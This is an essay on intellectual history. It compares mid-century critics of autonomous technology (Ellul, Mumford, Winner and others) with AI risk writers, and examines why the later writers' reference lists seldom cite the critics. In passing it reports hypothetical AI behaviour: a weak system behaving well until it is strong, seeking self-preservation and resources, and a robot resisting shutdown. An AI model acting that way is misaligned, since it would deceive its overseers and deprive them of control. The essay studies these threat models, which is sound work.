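# Why writers on AI risk rarely cited the mid-century critics of autonomous technology

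## Who were the critics of autonomous technology, and what did they claim?

Autonomous technology is the thesis that technology as a whole develops by its own logic and escapes human direction. Five writers developed influential versions of it between 1954 and 1970: the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, the American historian Lewis Mumford, and three German-born philosophers, Herbert Marcuse, Martin Heidegger and Günther Anders. In 1977 the American political theorist Langdon Winner brought much of this literature together under a single theme. The mid-century critics wrote about industrial society in general, including its factories, bureaucracies, broadcasting and nuclear weapons, and computers were a small part of their subject.

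From 1965 onwards, and in growing numbers after 2000, other writers argued that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Like the earlier critics, these AI risk writers described a human creation that its makers could no longer direct, but they seldom cited those critics. Possible reasons include a real difference between the two dangers and the critics' poor record as forecasters.

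### The five critics

Ellul (1964), in *The Technological Society*, gave the thesis its most sweeping form. The book had come out in French ten years earlier, when Ellul, a former Resistance leader, was a professor at the University of Bordeaux. Its central concept is technique, meaning all the methods that people choose rationally for their efficiency, in every field of human activity. Technique includes machines, but also propaganda, vocational guidance and the training of athletes.

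Ellul claimed that technique had begun to select and enlarge itself. He called the selection "automatism of technical choice" and argued that once people can compare methods by their efficiency, the comparison determines which one they use, and nobody really chooses. He called the enlargement "self-augmentation" and argued that each technique creates problems and opportunities that lead to further techniques, regardless of who is working on them. He thought technique had freed people from hunger and cold but had put them under an artificial necessity that was no less harsh.

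Ellul considered the proposed remedies and rejected them all. Communists expected history to turn technical society into freedom, and humanists hoped to regain control by adding "soul" to the machinery. Ellul thought both misunderstood the problem. Some technicians proposed more technique, including "thinking machines" that would mediate between people and their new surroundings, but Ellul classed these machines as only techniques of the second degree. Other technicians wanted to calculate the proper ends of society, which in his view meant leaving out every human need that could not be measured. He wrote that it was vanity to pretend anyone could check or guide the technical world.

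Mumford, who wrote on cities and architecture as well as machines, traced the machine back about five thousand years. In *The Myth of the Machine*, Mumford (1967) argued that the first great machine was made of people. The kings of Egypt and Mesopotamia assembled masses of labourers, gave each a fixed task, and punished even trivial disobedience. They used this labour to build pyramids, canals and walled cities. Mumford called a society organised this way a megamachine. In the second volume, Mumford (1970) insisted that it was literally a machine in the engineer's sense, a combination of resistant bodies organised to perform standardised motions.

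The second volume also describes a modern megamachine, which Mumford thought the Second World War and the Cold War had produced. In his account, the wartime American president replaced the king, and a secret enclave of scientists replaced the priesthood. Rewards partly replaced whips, and the constant threat of war held the system together. The "myth" in his title is the belief that such an organisation cannot be resisted and ultimately benefits those who do not oppose it.

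Marcuse had come to the United States as a refugee from Nazi Germany and belonged to the Frankfurt School, a circle of Marxist social theorists. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) he described a "society without opposition". He argued that advanced industrial society silences dissent chiefly by supplying comforts and shaping the wants they satisfy, so that the people with most reason to object come to need the system that confines them. Marcuse thought that class still existed, but when a worker and his boss watched the same television programme, he took this as a sign of how far the worker had absorbed the needs that keep the existing order going.

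Heidegger's essay "The Question Concerning Technology" (1954) argues that modern technology involves seeing everything as a stock of resources on call. He granted that technology consists of human activities and means to ends, but thought this description missed what was peculiar to the modern kind. In his example, a power station on the Rhine turns the river into a supplier of water pressure. People are seen this way too, and Heidegger pointed to the phrase "human resources" as evidence. Because this outlook determines in advance what counts as a problem or a solution, he thought nobody could escape it by managing technology better.

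Anders, a former student of Heidegger, published *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Human Beings") in 1956. He claimed that people can make more than they can imagine, feel or answer for. His main example was the atomic bomb, which lets a crew kill a whole city when no one can grieve in proportion to so many deaths. He also described a new kind of shame that people feel before machines. At a technology exhibition in California in 1942, he had watched a friend hide his hands behind his back, as though embarrassed that they were so clumsy compared with the precise machines on display.

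### Winner and the shared thesis

Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, grouped Ellul, Mumford, Marcuse and Heidegger with scientists and economists who shared their fear that technology was out of human control. He adapted the phrase "autonomous technology" from Ellul's "autonomous technique" and used it as a label for every version of this view. He also defended Ellul's broad definition of technique, on the grounds that English speakers by then used "technology" just as broadly, for tools, methods and organisations together, though he had some trouble with the definition's claim of "absolute efficiency". Winner had studied political theory at Berkeley during the protests of the 1960s, and he traced his interest in the subject to a speech there in December 1964, when the speaker urged students to throw their bodies on the gears of the machine and make it stop.

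Winner was more measured than most of the people he wrote about. He conceded that the idea of autonomous technology was on its surface "patently bizarre", and asked why so many level-headed people had come to hold it. He concluded that modern experience had shaken the ordinary assumptions that people know best what they have made, that they control it, and that a tool is neutral until somebody uses it. The political theorist George Kateb had ridiculed the notion that machines would acquire a will of their own and turn people into servants, and Winner found much sense in such criticism. He called his own approach one-sided, and warned that belief in autonomous technology had sometimes accompanied antimodern and even fascist philosophies. He still pursued the theme because he thought the usual ways of discussing politics overlooked the questions it raised.

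The critics of autonomous technology claimed that technology develops by its own logic, that people adapt to it, and that no one is in charge. Not every critic held all three claims equally strongly.

This logic is partly one of efficiency, as in Ellul, and partly one of rivalry. Winner quotes the physicist Werner Heisenberg, who observed that nations that combined science with engineering had become dominant, so nations with no inclination to do so had to follow. On either account, people may adopt a technology they dislike.

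Winner called the adjustment of human ends to the available means "reverse adaptation." Ellul thought that as means multiplied, people lost sight of their ends, until an advanced technique could deprive them of the comfort that earlier techniques had promised. His examples included the scientists isolated in the desert at Los Alamos and the would-be astronauts in their training camps. Marcuse and Anders examined the same change in what people want and what embarrasses them.

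The claim that no one is in charge is the easiest to dispute. Ellul derived it from the way technique grows. If efficiency determines the method, the official who signs the order has decided very little. Winner added that technical knowledge had become so specialised that each expert understood a fragment and little of the rest, so nobody understood the whole. The economist Seymour Melman objected that people may be captives, "but only of other men", and that talk of humanity in the grip of its weapons made it harder to do anything about them. He preferred to identify the top decision-makers. Such talk can also excuse those decision-makers. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, offered runaway technology as a partial excuse for the regime's crimes. Winner rejected the excuse but was struck by how willingly European and American audiences had accepted it.

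This last claim doesn't fit Mumford's view, since his megamachine has a king or president at the top and a minority that profits from it. He was also more hopeful than Ellul. In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, he found a conflict between personal autonomy and centralised organisation deep within technology itself, but he believed that a humane, smaller-scale tradition had survived and that Western societies could return to it. The return would take something like a spontaneous religious conversion, but he thought it possible, and on the jacket of *The Myth of the Machine* his publisher promised readers that the errors of the age were not inevitable. Mumford thought the belief that the machine is irresistible was part of its hold on people, and Ellul's verdict comes close to that belief.

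According to The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*, Ellul submitted a long essay to a conference in the early 1960s, questioning whether rational control of technology was still possible. The conference's editor wanted to put technology "in the control of reason", and the participants, who did not share Ellul's doubts, argued over the essay in his absence. Marcuse held a position somewhere between Ellul's and Mumford's. He thought that automation could free people from toil if society used it for other purposes, but he had little confidence that this would happen. Heidegger thought the wish to master technology was itself a product of the outlook he was describing.

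### The AI risk writers

The takeover argument is that an AI system with its own goals could seize control from humans. It starts from an idea of the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965) that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Such a machine could build a better successor, which could do the same, in what Good called an intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, wrote in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008) that such a system could destroy people without hating them, because it could use the matter in their bodies for other things. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any final goal gives an intelligent system reason to preserve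 itself and gather resources, and that a system that is still weak has reason to behave well until it is strong. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), blamed the danger on the practice of giving machines fixed objectives. For example, a robot sent for coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

The structural argument holds that competition and incentives could remove human control without any AI system seizing it. Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, gave an early version in "What Failure Looks Like" (2019). He argued that machine learning makes institutions better at whatever they can measure, such as reducing reported crime, and that the gap between the measure and what people care about widens until people can no longer correct it. The second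 half of his essay, on systems that seek influence, is closer to the takeover argument. In "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like" (2021), Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, imagined companies that automate one management job after another to keep up with their rivals. The companies end up trading mostly with each other and using up resources that people need to live. "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, gave the argument its current name and describes how humans could lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state.

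Much in these works will be familiar to readers of the older books. The companies Critch describes automate for much the same reason that the nations Heisenberg describes took up science. Christiano's worry about institutions that pursue what they can measure resembles Ellul's complaint about technicians who would admit only the human needs they could put into numbers. Some of the vocabulary also recurs. The biologist René Dubos, whom Winner quotes, wrote of the need to avoid a "technological take-over" and to make technology a servant again. Winner thought modern experience had shaken the assumptions that makers understand and control what they have made, and AI risk writers reject those assumptions about the developers of advanced AI.

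The critics also had some contact with computer science. Winner thanked MIT colleagues for comments on his drafts, including Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA. Most of the later authors did not cite Ellul or Winner, even to disagree with them, which is surprising given how much the two groups had in common.

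## How rarely were they cited?

Four substantial works on AI risk published between 2020 and 2025 do not cite Ellul, Mumford, Marcuse, Heidegger or Anders. Winner is also missing from the three reference lists that the search covered in full.

The four works treat the loss of human control in different ways. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Critch and Krueger set out 29 directions for technical research that might keep AI from causing human extinction. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between companies and between countries will favour AI systems that promote their own spread, much as it favours selfish animals. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), contrasted a single catastrophe caused by a superintelligent machine with a series of smaller harms that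 weaken society until some shock makes it collapse. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues described how people could lose their influence without any machine seizing it.

For comparison, the last column of the table shows four older authors whom AI risk writers treat as forerunners: the novelist Samuel Butler, the mathematician Alan Turing, Good, and Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines).

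| Work | Ellul, Mumford, Marcuse, Heidegger, Anders | Winner | Butler, Turing, Wiener, Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch and Krueger (2020) | None | Not checked | Good, but not Butler; Turing and Wiener not checked |
| Hendrycks (2023) | None | No | Good only |
| Kasirzadeh (2024) | None | No | All four |
| Kulveit and colleagues (2025) | None | No | None |

The search of Critch and Krueger's references covered only A to N, so it would have found the five critics but not Winner. The table omits eight other works, most of them better known, because their references have not been checked: Bostrom's "Existential Risks" (2002) and *Superintelligence*, Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), Christiano's "What Failure Looks Like", Russell's *Human Compatible*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Yudkowsky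 and Nate Soares. These works are therefore not evidence for or against the claim that AI risk writers passed over the critics.

### What the lists do contain

The reference lists are too long and varied for their size or scope to explain the gap. Hendrycks's list has 87 entries, and most of the older ones concern evolution. Ten entries, including John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, date from between 1954, when Heidegger's essay and the French edition of Ellul's book appeared, and 1977, when Winner's book did.

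Hendrycks used these sources for an argument close to Ellul's. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that they pass on their traits, and that some traits lead to more copies than others. Hendrycks thought that car designs and legal systems meet these conditions as well as animals do, and that AI systems will too, because companies will copy the systems that perform best and drop the rest. He argued that a company that refuses to hand work over to AI will be outcompeted, like a clothing firm that insists on manual looms. He considered the objection that this is artificial selection because developers do the choosing, but answered that people nominally in charge mostly choose what competition requires, so the distinction has little use. Ellul had made nearly the same point about anyone who compares methods by their efficiency. Towards the end, Hendrycks granted that people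 have long lived alongside technologies, cultures and governments that they find hard to influence. This is a mild form of the thesis of autonomous technology, and he gave no source for it.

Kasirzadeh used a method from the critics' own decades, systems analysis, which treats society as a set of connected parts and traces how a disturbance spreads between them. She remarked that writers on AI catastrophe don't usually work this way. Her reference list therefore includes *General System Theory* (1968), by the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy, and *World Dynamics* (1971), by the engineer Jay Forrester. It also includes Christopher Zeeman's mathematical work *Catastrophe Theory*, published in the same year as Winner's *Autonomous Technology*. She also cites living critics of technology, including Shoshana Zuboff on surveillance by technology companies and Kate Crawford on AI's harm to the planet.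 One entry, on failures in algorithmic trading, comes from *Social Studies of Science*, a journal of science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science, technology and society shape one another.

Critch and Krueger cited studies of disasters and of organisations that avoid them, including works on Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Chernobyl and groupthink, as well as one on the history of aqueducts. They also cited Rousseau in a historical note on social contract theory, which they added to their proposal that AI systems should learn to respect the unwritten terms of a society.

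Critch and Krueger could have cited Ellul in one of their examples, in which a woman who runs a small business starts a blog to attract clients. Her competitors pay a firm to push their pages up Google's rankings, so she lets a similar firm handle her layout. When she still falls behind, she hands over the headlines, and eventually the firm writes every post. Nobody forces her to do this, but at each step she would lose ground by refusing. They used the story to introduce the game theory problem of whether there are economic and social roles in which nobody would have much reason to replace a human with an AI system.

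All four works defined their contribution against other writing on AI. Critch and Krueger compared theirs with five research agendas, the oldest from 2014. Hendrycks appended a table contrasting his view ("evolutionary forces erode us") with earlier accounts of AI risk ("fanatical optimizer destroys us"). Kasirzadeh drew a contrast with the sudden catastrophe that Bostrom and Ord had described, and Kulveit and colleagues drew one with an abrupt takeover. An author who asks what is new relative to Bostrom has no particular need to mention Ellul. As a result, the idea of a slow loss of control, which Ellul and Mumford had described at length, can look newer than it is.

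### The forerunners they chose

Of the four, Kasirzadeh gives the fullest account of earlier warnings. It begins with Butler, whose 1863 newspaper article raised the possibility that machines would come to dominate people. She credits Turing with warning that intelligent machines would eventually take control, and Wiener with warning against giving machines purposes that differ from what people want. Good follows, with his worries about the ultraintelligent machine. She then skips to Bostrom in 2002, passing over the years in which Mumford's two volumes and Winner's book came out. The reading list on AI and extinction that Critch and Krueger recommend has a similar gap. Its three items are Good's essay, Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and a 2012 article by Bostrom.

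Much of this pedigree already appears in Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), although he did not write it as a warning about AI. The essay traces the idea that people might use technology to outgrow their biological limits. Its discussion of thinking machines begins with the golem of Jewish legend and the sorcerer's apprentice, whose broom Bostrom treats as a case of technology out of control. It then moves to Karel Čapek's 1921 play, in which robots destroy their makers, and to Turing, Good and the writer Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would be possible within thirty years. Bostrom cites Turing's article for its test of whether a computer can pass for a person, while Kasirzadeh cites the same article for its warning.

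One passage in Bostrom's essay touches on the critics' subject. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his late colleague John von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it was making to human life. It seemed to them to be approaching a "singularity", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam was writing about technology in general, four years after Ellul's book came out in France, but Bostrom noted that the word now often refers more specifically to a very fast and radical change caused by AI that improves itself.

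Bostrom drew on novelists for the political side of the subject. His example of a population kept docile by comfort and conditioning is Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, although Marcuse had written a book of social theory about something very similar. Bostrom did mention reactions against "the rule of instrumental reason", a phrase close to the Frankfurt School's vocabulary. He attributed these reactions to some postmodernist writings, the New Age movement, deep environmentalism and parts of the anti-globalisation movement, without naming any author.

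Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good wrote about machines that think or pursue goals, and the takeover argument starts from such machines. Ellul mentioned thinking machines mainly to dismiss them as another form of technique. Someone looking for early warnings about intelligent machines will find Good and has little reason to consider Ellul.

But this doesn't explain every omission. Hendrycks argues that AI systems evolve by natural selection and cites two books by Darwin, but not Butler's article "Darwin among the Machines". He can hardly have found it irrelevant or too hostile to technology. He may not have known it or needed it, and the same could be true of Ellul's work.

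### The hardest case

The difference in subject is a weaker excuse for Kulveit and colleagues, because their argument does not require any AI system to want power. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well so far because these systems needed human work and cooperation. Workers' pay has stayed at about 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and their spending gives producers a reason to make what they want. A government that relies on taxes also depends on its citizens. Once AI does the work, people have less influence over both producers and governments.

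Competition then makes the process hard to stop. Companies that insist on close human oversight fall behind those that don't, as do states that rely on people for defence and administration. If machines draft and interpret the laws, the laws may come to suit machines, until citizens can't understand them without AI. Readers of Winner would recognise both the competitive pressure and the rules that fit the machinery.

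None of the six names appears among the paper's 70 references. Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good, the usual forerunners of the takeover argument, are missing too, and the paper cites no other early tradition in their place. Only three references date from before 1980: a paper on economic growth by Nicholas Kaldor, Marshall McLuhan's *The Gutenberg Galaxy* (1962) and Elizabeth Eisenstein's history of the printing press.

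Kulveit and colleagues surveyed related work, but the oldest item in the philosophy part is Bostrom's 2002 article, and the oldest in the part on economics, history and sociology dates from 2015. Some passages they quote there closely resemble what the mid-century critics wrote. MacInnes and co-authors wrote in 2024 that when states compete, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Ellul had said this of efficiency, with less emphasis on rivals. Leggett, in 2021, described corporations as "machines that enforce a singleness of purpose", and Mumford had written two volumes based on the idea that an organisation of people can be a machine.

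The paper also lists disciplines that a solution is likely to need: economics, political science, sociology, cultural studies, complex systems, anthropology and institutional theory. These are only examples, but they include neither the philosophy of technology nor STS. Elsewhere the paper calls for historical analysis of similar dynamics in past technological transitions. Mumford had attempted such a history, beginning with the pyramids.

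The critics would also have been useful to these writers as opponents. Kulveit and colleagues assume that today's large systems are "fairly aligned", meaning that they broadly produce what people want, though the paper does not claim that they are ethical or just. Marcuse would have objected to this assumption, because satisfying wants that a system has itself shaped is poor evidence that the system serves people. The paper's definition of alignment does not answer this objection. If Marcuse was right, people lost a good deal of their influence before AI arrived, and the paper's account of what AI would take away needs some adjustment.

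The list includes two social theorists whose work is close to that of the critics, but neither reference leads to the critics themselves. McLuhan, a Canadian writer on media, belonged to their generation and thought that printing had changed the minds of the people who used it. Anthony Giddens, a British sociologist, is cited to support the premise that people influence the large systems they live in and these systems in turn shape their future.

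The 2015 article, "On Technological Determinism" by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, does lead to the critics. Technological determinism is the family of views that technology develops largely on its own and shapes society more than society shapes it. Dafoe cites Winner, so a reader who followed the references from *Gradual Disempowerment* would reach Winner in two steps and Ellul in three.

Kulveit and colleagues give Dafoe's article one sentence, citing it for the claim that economic and military competition constrains what happens on a large scale, even if everyone is free to ignore the competition locally and for a time. Heisenberg had made much the same point in his remark about rival nations. The citation conveys little else of the critics' argument. It leaves out Ellul's view that the more efficient method wins whether or not there is a rival, and reverse adaptation, which interested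 Winner as much as competition did.

None of the other three lists includes Dafoe's article, though writers on AI risk did read him, mostly for his other work. Kasirzadeh cites a report that Dafoe co-wrote on malicious uses of AI, and Critch and Krueger cite a survey of expert forecasts that he also co-wrote. He works on AI governance at Google DeepMind and previously did so at the Centre for the Governance of AI. In February 2025, the month after *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared, he discussed technological determinism on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

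These findings hold for the January 2025 text of *Gradual Disempowerment*. A later version may have a different list.

### How much the missing names prove

Four lists are a small sample, and the works are not independent. David Krueger co-wrote the earliest and the latest, and Kulveit and colleagues cite the other three. The table would look much as it does if a single circle of people who read each other's work had never come across Ellul. The table also includes no work from before 2020, when the field was smaller and its authors may have had different citation habits.

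To say the critics were rarely cited, we need to compare them with other writers. Good appears in three of the four lists and the critics in none, which fits a preference for writers on machine intelligence. But Butler appears in only one, and four lists are too few to distinguish one citation from none, so AI risk writers may be no less likely to cite Ellul than Butler. A better test would include other people who write about the effects of technology, such as economists who study automation. If they hardly ever cite Mumford either, the habits of AI risk writers need no special explanation.

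The unchecked books matter more than their number suggests, because a book such as *Superintelligence* or *Human Compatible* has room to discuss predecessors, while a technical paper has space mainly for the work it builds on. Ellul's absence from the notes of those books would be stronger evidence that the field ignored him than his absence from a list of research problems. A serious discussion of him in just one of them would greatly weaken that claim.

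Even a complete count would measure only what writers cited, and they may have read much more. People leave out books they read long ago or dislike, and books whose ideas reached them through somebody else. Bostrom's phrase about instrumental reason suggests that he at least knew of the Frankfurt School's complaint, perhaps indirectly. Critch and Krueger thank Dafoe for editorial feedback. Dafoe's article on technological determinism, which refers to Winner, was published five years before their work, so at least one person who commented on it knew this literature.

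## Were the two groups describing the same danger?

The simplest explanation for the rare citations is that the mid-century critics wrote about a different danger. An author who fears a hostile machine has little reason to cite a book about bureaucracy and advertising. If so, authors whose fears resemble Ellul's or Winner's would have cited them more often than other authors did.

### Machines with goals

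In the takeover argument, people lose control because a machine has goals and acts on them. Bostrom's example is an AI tasked with making paperclips, which might turn the whole planet into a paperclip factory at the expense of human life. Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, finds similar worries at the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy group. According to the group's report on catastrophic risks (Hendrycks et al., 2023), an AI system might pursue a badly chosen objective to extremes, its goals might drift as its surroundings changed, or it might seek power so that nobody could hinder its work.

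The critics did not think machines wanted anything. Ellul did write as if technique had a will, in phrases such as "technique pursues its own course", and some readers complained that he had turned an abstraction into a person. Winner defended the phrasing as a metaphor. He thought people had put so much of their lives into their methods and organisations that neither could now function without the other. He also denied that anyone in this tradition believed technology ran itself. People direct it, but they have less say over where it goes than the ordinary idea of using a tool suggests.

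Winner knew the takeover story from film, and described *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, in which a computer takes control of the American and Soviet defence systems and locks up the scientist who created it. He thought Hollywood often handled such stories vulgarly, but he found the living machine a useful symbol of people who hand their abilities over to the things they make and then experience those abilities as foreign. He thought it a mistake to think the life arises in the machine itself. Bostrom's argument, however, depends on the possibility that engineers could build a machine with its own aims and the intelligence to pursue them. Winner says little about what those aims might be or whether the engineers could confine the machine.

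The two concerns are far apart on drifting goals. The Center for AI Safety worried that the machine's goals would change, while Winner worried about the goals of the people using it.

### How means can change ends

In reverse adaptation, people adjust their ends to fit the available means. This contradicts the usual picture of how people use technology, in which a person has an aim, chooses a tool, and judges the result against the aim. Winner thought large technical systems seldom worked that way.

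One of Winner's examples is school testing in the United States. Because computers marked the College Board's university entrance examinations, the examinations could measure only what a pupil could show by pencilling in squares for four hours. Many pupils in their last year of school spent most of their time practising for these tests. According to an official of the testing organisation, teachers warned that if the Board did not test writing, schools would not value it and teachers would not require it. A test meant to measure education had begun to determine what pupils learned, and in his account this can happen without anyone wanting it.

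Organisations sometimes deliberately seek new goals to keep themselves going. After landing people on the moon, NASA proposed a space shuttle, missions to Mars, Venus and Jupiter, and colonies in space. Winner thought the argument for every project was the same, that the great team of people and equipment must not fall apart. He listed four other ways large organisations escape the control people expect to have over them. They dominate their markets, influence the politicians and agencies that regulate them, stimulate the wants they satisfy, and announce threats or shortages that seem to require them to expand. Power companies combined the last two when they spent millions advertising appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning of an energy crisis.

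Winner thought people really felt the resulting wants. A person who says he must have an automatic garage door opener does feel the need, but largely because a company set out to create it. Winner offered reverse adaptation as a hypothesis about a growing tendency, and allowed that even in large systems people may sometimes choose their ends before their means. He suggested testing the hypothesis by working out how much of the federal budget, or of consumer spending, fitted each description, but did not attempt the calculation himself.

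### What happens when institutions no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues begin with how people keep institutions working in their interest. People do this deliberately by voting, striking and boycotting companies, but Kulveit and colleagues think most of the influence comes from institutions' need for people's work and thought. Governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs human police, who can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow him. A harmful ideology needs living believers, so if it ruins the communities that adopt it, it tends to disappear with them. Because institutions have always needed people, it is easy to overlook how much this need restrains them.

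AI could remove the need for people's work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people in nearly all kinds of mental work, and their case depends heavily on this difference. They cite states that live on oil revenue as a partial precedent. A government that does not rely on taxing its citizens has less reason to listen to them, and it can use its wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal. A government that lived on the profits of AI might also have automated police and soldiers, and so less need to keep anyone loyal.

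Companies and countries that keep humans involved are at a competitive disadvantage. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people, but have few such obligations for AI systems. Workers who expect AI to take over an occupation have less reason to train for it, and the resulting shortage makes AI more necessary.

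Losses in the economy, culture and the state can then reinforce one another. If wages collapse and the government supports everyone with taxes on AI companies, citizens depend on the government, but it no longer depends on their taxes. A measure that protects their incomes therefore weakens their political position. If the government also restricts what AI systems can publish, to protect human culture, it gains more power over what citizens hear and believe. The companies that profit from replacing people can also spend their money on changing laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

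Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today but have little say in what the economy produces or what the government does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues compare such people to cattle on an industrial farm, which are fed and housed by a system they neither understand nor influence. They think the process could end in human extinction even if no AI system planned it.

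### What the two accounts share

Much of this would have been familiar to Winner. The power companies he described advertised and lobbied for the same reasons as the companies in the newer account. Following Ellul, he also described how competition forces people to adapt. They are free to despise the way of life that suits a technological society, but they are at a disadvantage whenever they compete with someone who accepts it.

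Neither account gives much control to the people at the top. Winner noted that Marx had seen a master behind the factory's machinery, the capitalist who owned it. Ellul and Marcuse thought this master had become unnecessary. As Winner explained their view, an elite might have a comfortable seat for the ride without steering. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians in a similar position, still passing laws but asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them, and what the existing law is.

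The main difference is whether the system still needs ordinary people. The organisations in Winner's account change people's wants because they need customers and political support. Reverse adaptation therefore presupposes some dependence on people, even if only on their willingness to buy things. Gradual disempowerment may begin in much the same way, with AI companions and entertainment that change what people want. But if people lose their incomes and political weight, companies and governments eventually have little reason to persuade them of anything, and neglect becomes a greater danger than manipulation.

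The critics came close to the idea that a system might stop supporting people once it could run without them. Winner discussed E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", in which people live underground and a Machine supplies all their needs. One of them, Kuno, says that they are only the blood corpuscles in its arteries, and that it would let them die if it could work without them. Winner was interested mainly in how relying on the Machine had made people passive and dispirited, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with how far such a system depends on people and what would follow if it no longer did.

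Winner also discussed Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano*, in which technicians record a machinist's movements so that a computer can do his job. He treated the replacement of workers mainly as a loss of purpose, since people who lose their function may find they have nothing to do or be. The newer argument adds a loss of bargaining power, because replaced workers can no longer threaten to stop working. This addition is substantial, but authors could have explained it by citing Winner and saying where they went further.

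### Has control already been lost?

Heystee, a scholar at Memorial University, used Ellul to argue that the future Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety fear has already arrived. Heystee calls something out of control if it works against human interests or purposes and there is no obvious way to make it serve them again. Technological society already fits this definition because it pursues efficiency whether or not people have chosen that goal. Heystee avoids the word "rogue", which AI risk writers might use, because it would imply open conflict. Most people cooperate willingly because their education has taught them to want what an efficient society can provide.

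Heystee first argues that Bostrom and the Center worry about losing control of a particular machine, and so consider remedies such as physically confining it. Technique, in Ellul's sense, consists of methods that people use everywhere, which nobody can confine or switch off. Heystee also thinks that Bostrom and the Center exaggerate people's freedom to develop the good parts of a technology and leave out the bad. Ellul's example was nuclear power, which he thought researchers could not have developed without first building the atomic bomb. Finally, Heystee objects that warnings about future machines imply that people control the ones they already have.

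Domination and extinction are different outcomes. The people in Ellul's technological society are alive, and many of them are comfortable. Heystee notes that Ellul also allowed for individual resistance, and that if enough people resisted, they might change the direction of society in ways nobody could foresee. After extinction, no one would be left to resist. So even if Heystee is right about the present, Bostrom still has reason to worry about something worse.

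Heystee largely accepts this and is willing to defer to Bostrom and the Center on how likely a dangerous superintelligence is and what it might do. Heystee objects that concern about a future machine distracts people from the control they have already lost. This objection is about which problem deserves attention, and it does not refute the takeover argument.

AI risk writers have responded to a similar argument about companies. The video transcript *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* presents its proponents' case that the world already contains misaligned superintelligences, because a company can outperform individual people at many mental tasks and pursues profit even where profit conflicts with human goals. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, replies that companies greatly outperform an individual only on work they can divide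 among huge numbers of employees. On other tasks they are at best about as good as a very able person. The same reply counts against any attempt to treat Ellul's technological society as a superintelligence, because although that society may absorb its opponents, it cannot devise a plan that none of them could have thought of.

Heystee's point about choice is harder to answer. The history of nuclear research is weak evidence that developers can never choose which parts of a technology to build. But even if they sometimes can, the takeover argument has a problem. Bostrom's advice to program AI carefully is useful only if developers are free to follow it. If competition forces them to move quickly, they may recognise the danger and build the machine anyway. Heystee observes that, in its own report, the Center expected such pressure to guide AI development at the expense of safety. An author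 worried about takeover might therefore need something like Ellul's theory to explain why anyone would build a machine that so many people had warned against.

These objections apply less to *Gradual Disempowerment*. Kulveit and colleagues do not rely on confining a particular machine, since they think people could lose control even if every AI system did what it was asked to do. They also expect that limits on AI would mostly delay the loss of control, because companies and countries would have strong reasons to evade them. However, they place that loss in the future and believe people can still intervene. Ellul would have disagreed with them about the present, but both would have been arguing about the same subject.

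### Which authors the explanation fits

In making the takeover argument, Bostrom and Yudkowsky mainly wanted to know what a machine more intelligent than people would do, a question the critics had not studied. That is a good reason not to cite them. The critics had more to say about why competitors might build such a machine, but an author could explain that with economics or the history of arms races. This part of the explanation is plausible but untested, because the reference lists of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's best-known works have not been checked.

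A difference in subject does not explain the missing citations in works that make the structural argument. The four works whose reference lists are known all make this argument or something close to it, and none cites the five critics. If similarity of subject determined citations, at least *Gradual Disempowerment* should have mentioned Ellul or Winner.

Kulveit and colleagues included work in their survey that was only loosely related to their own argument. They cited Robin Hanson's book about an economy of uploaded human minds, and an article that used the decline of the English landed aristocracy to show that owning capital does not guarantee power. By that standard Winner's book was easily relevant enough to include, even if AI's ability to replace people altogether makes the danger new. They must either not have known the book or have had some other reason for leaving it out.

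## Did academic distance keep the critics out?

AI risk writers may never have come across the critics, because few of them trained or published in the fields that study technology and society. If that explains the missing citations, AI risk writers with a background in social science would probably have cited Ellul and Winner more often than computer scientists did. But by 2000, when AI risk writing began to grow, most specialists in technology and society had also stopped drawing on the critics. An AI researcher who asked one of them for advice might have heard Ellul mentioned only as an example of how not to think about technology.

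### How the specialists dropped the critics

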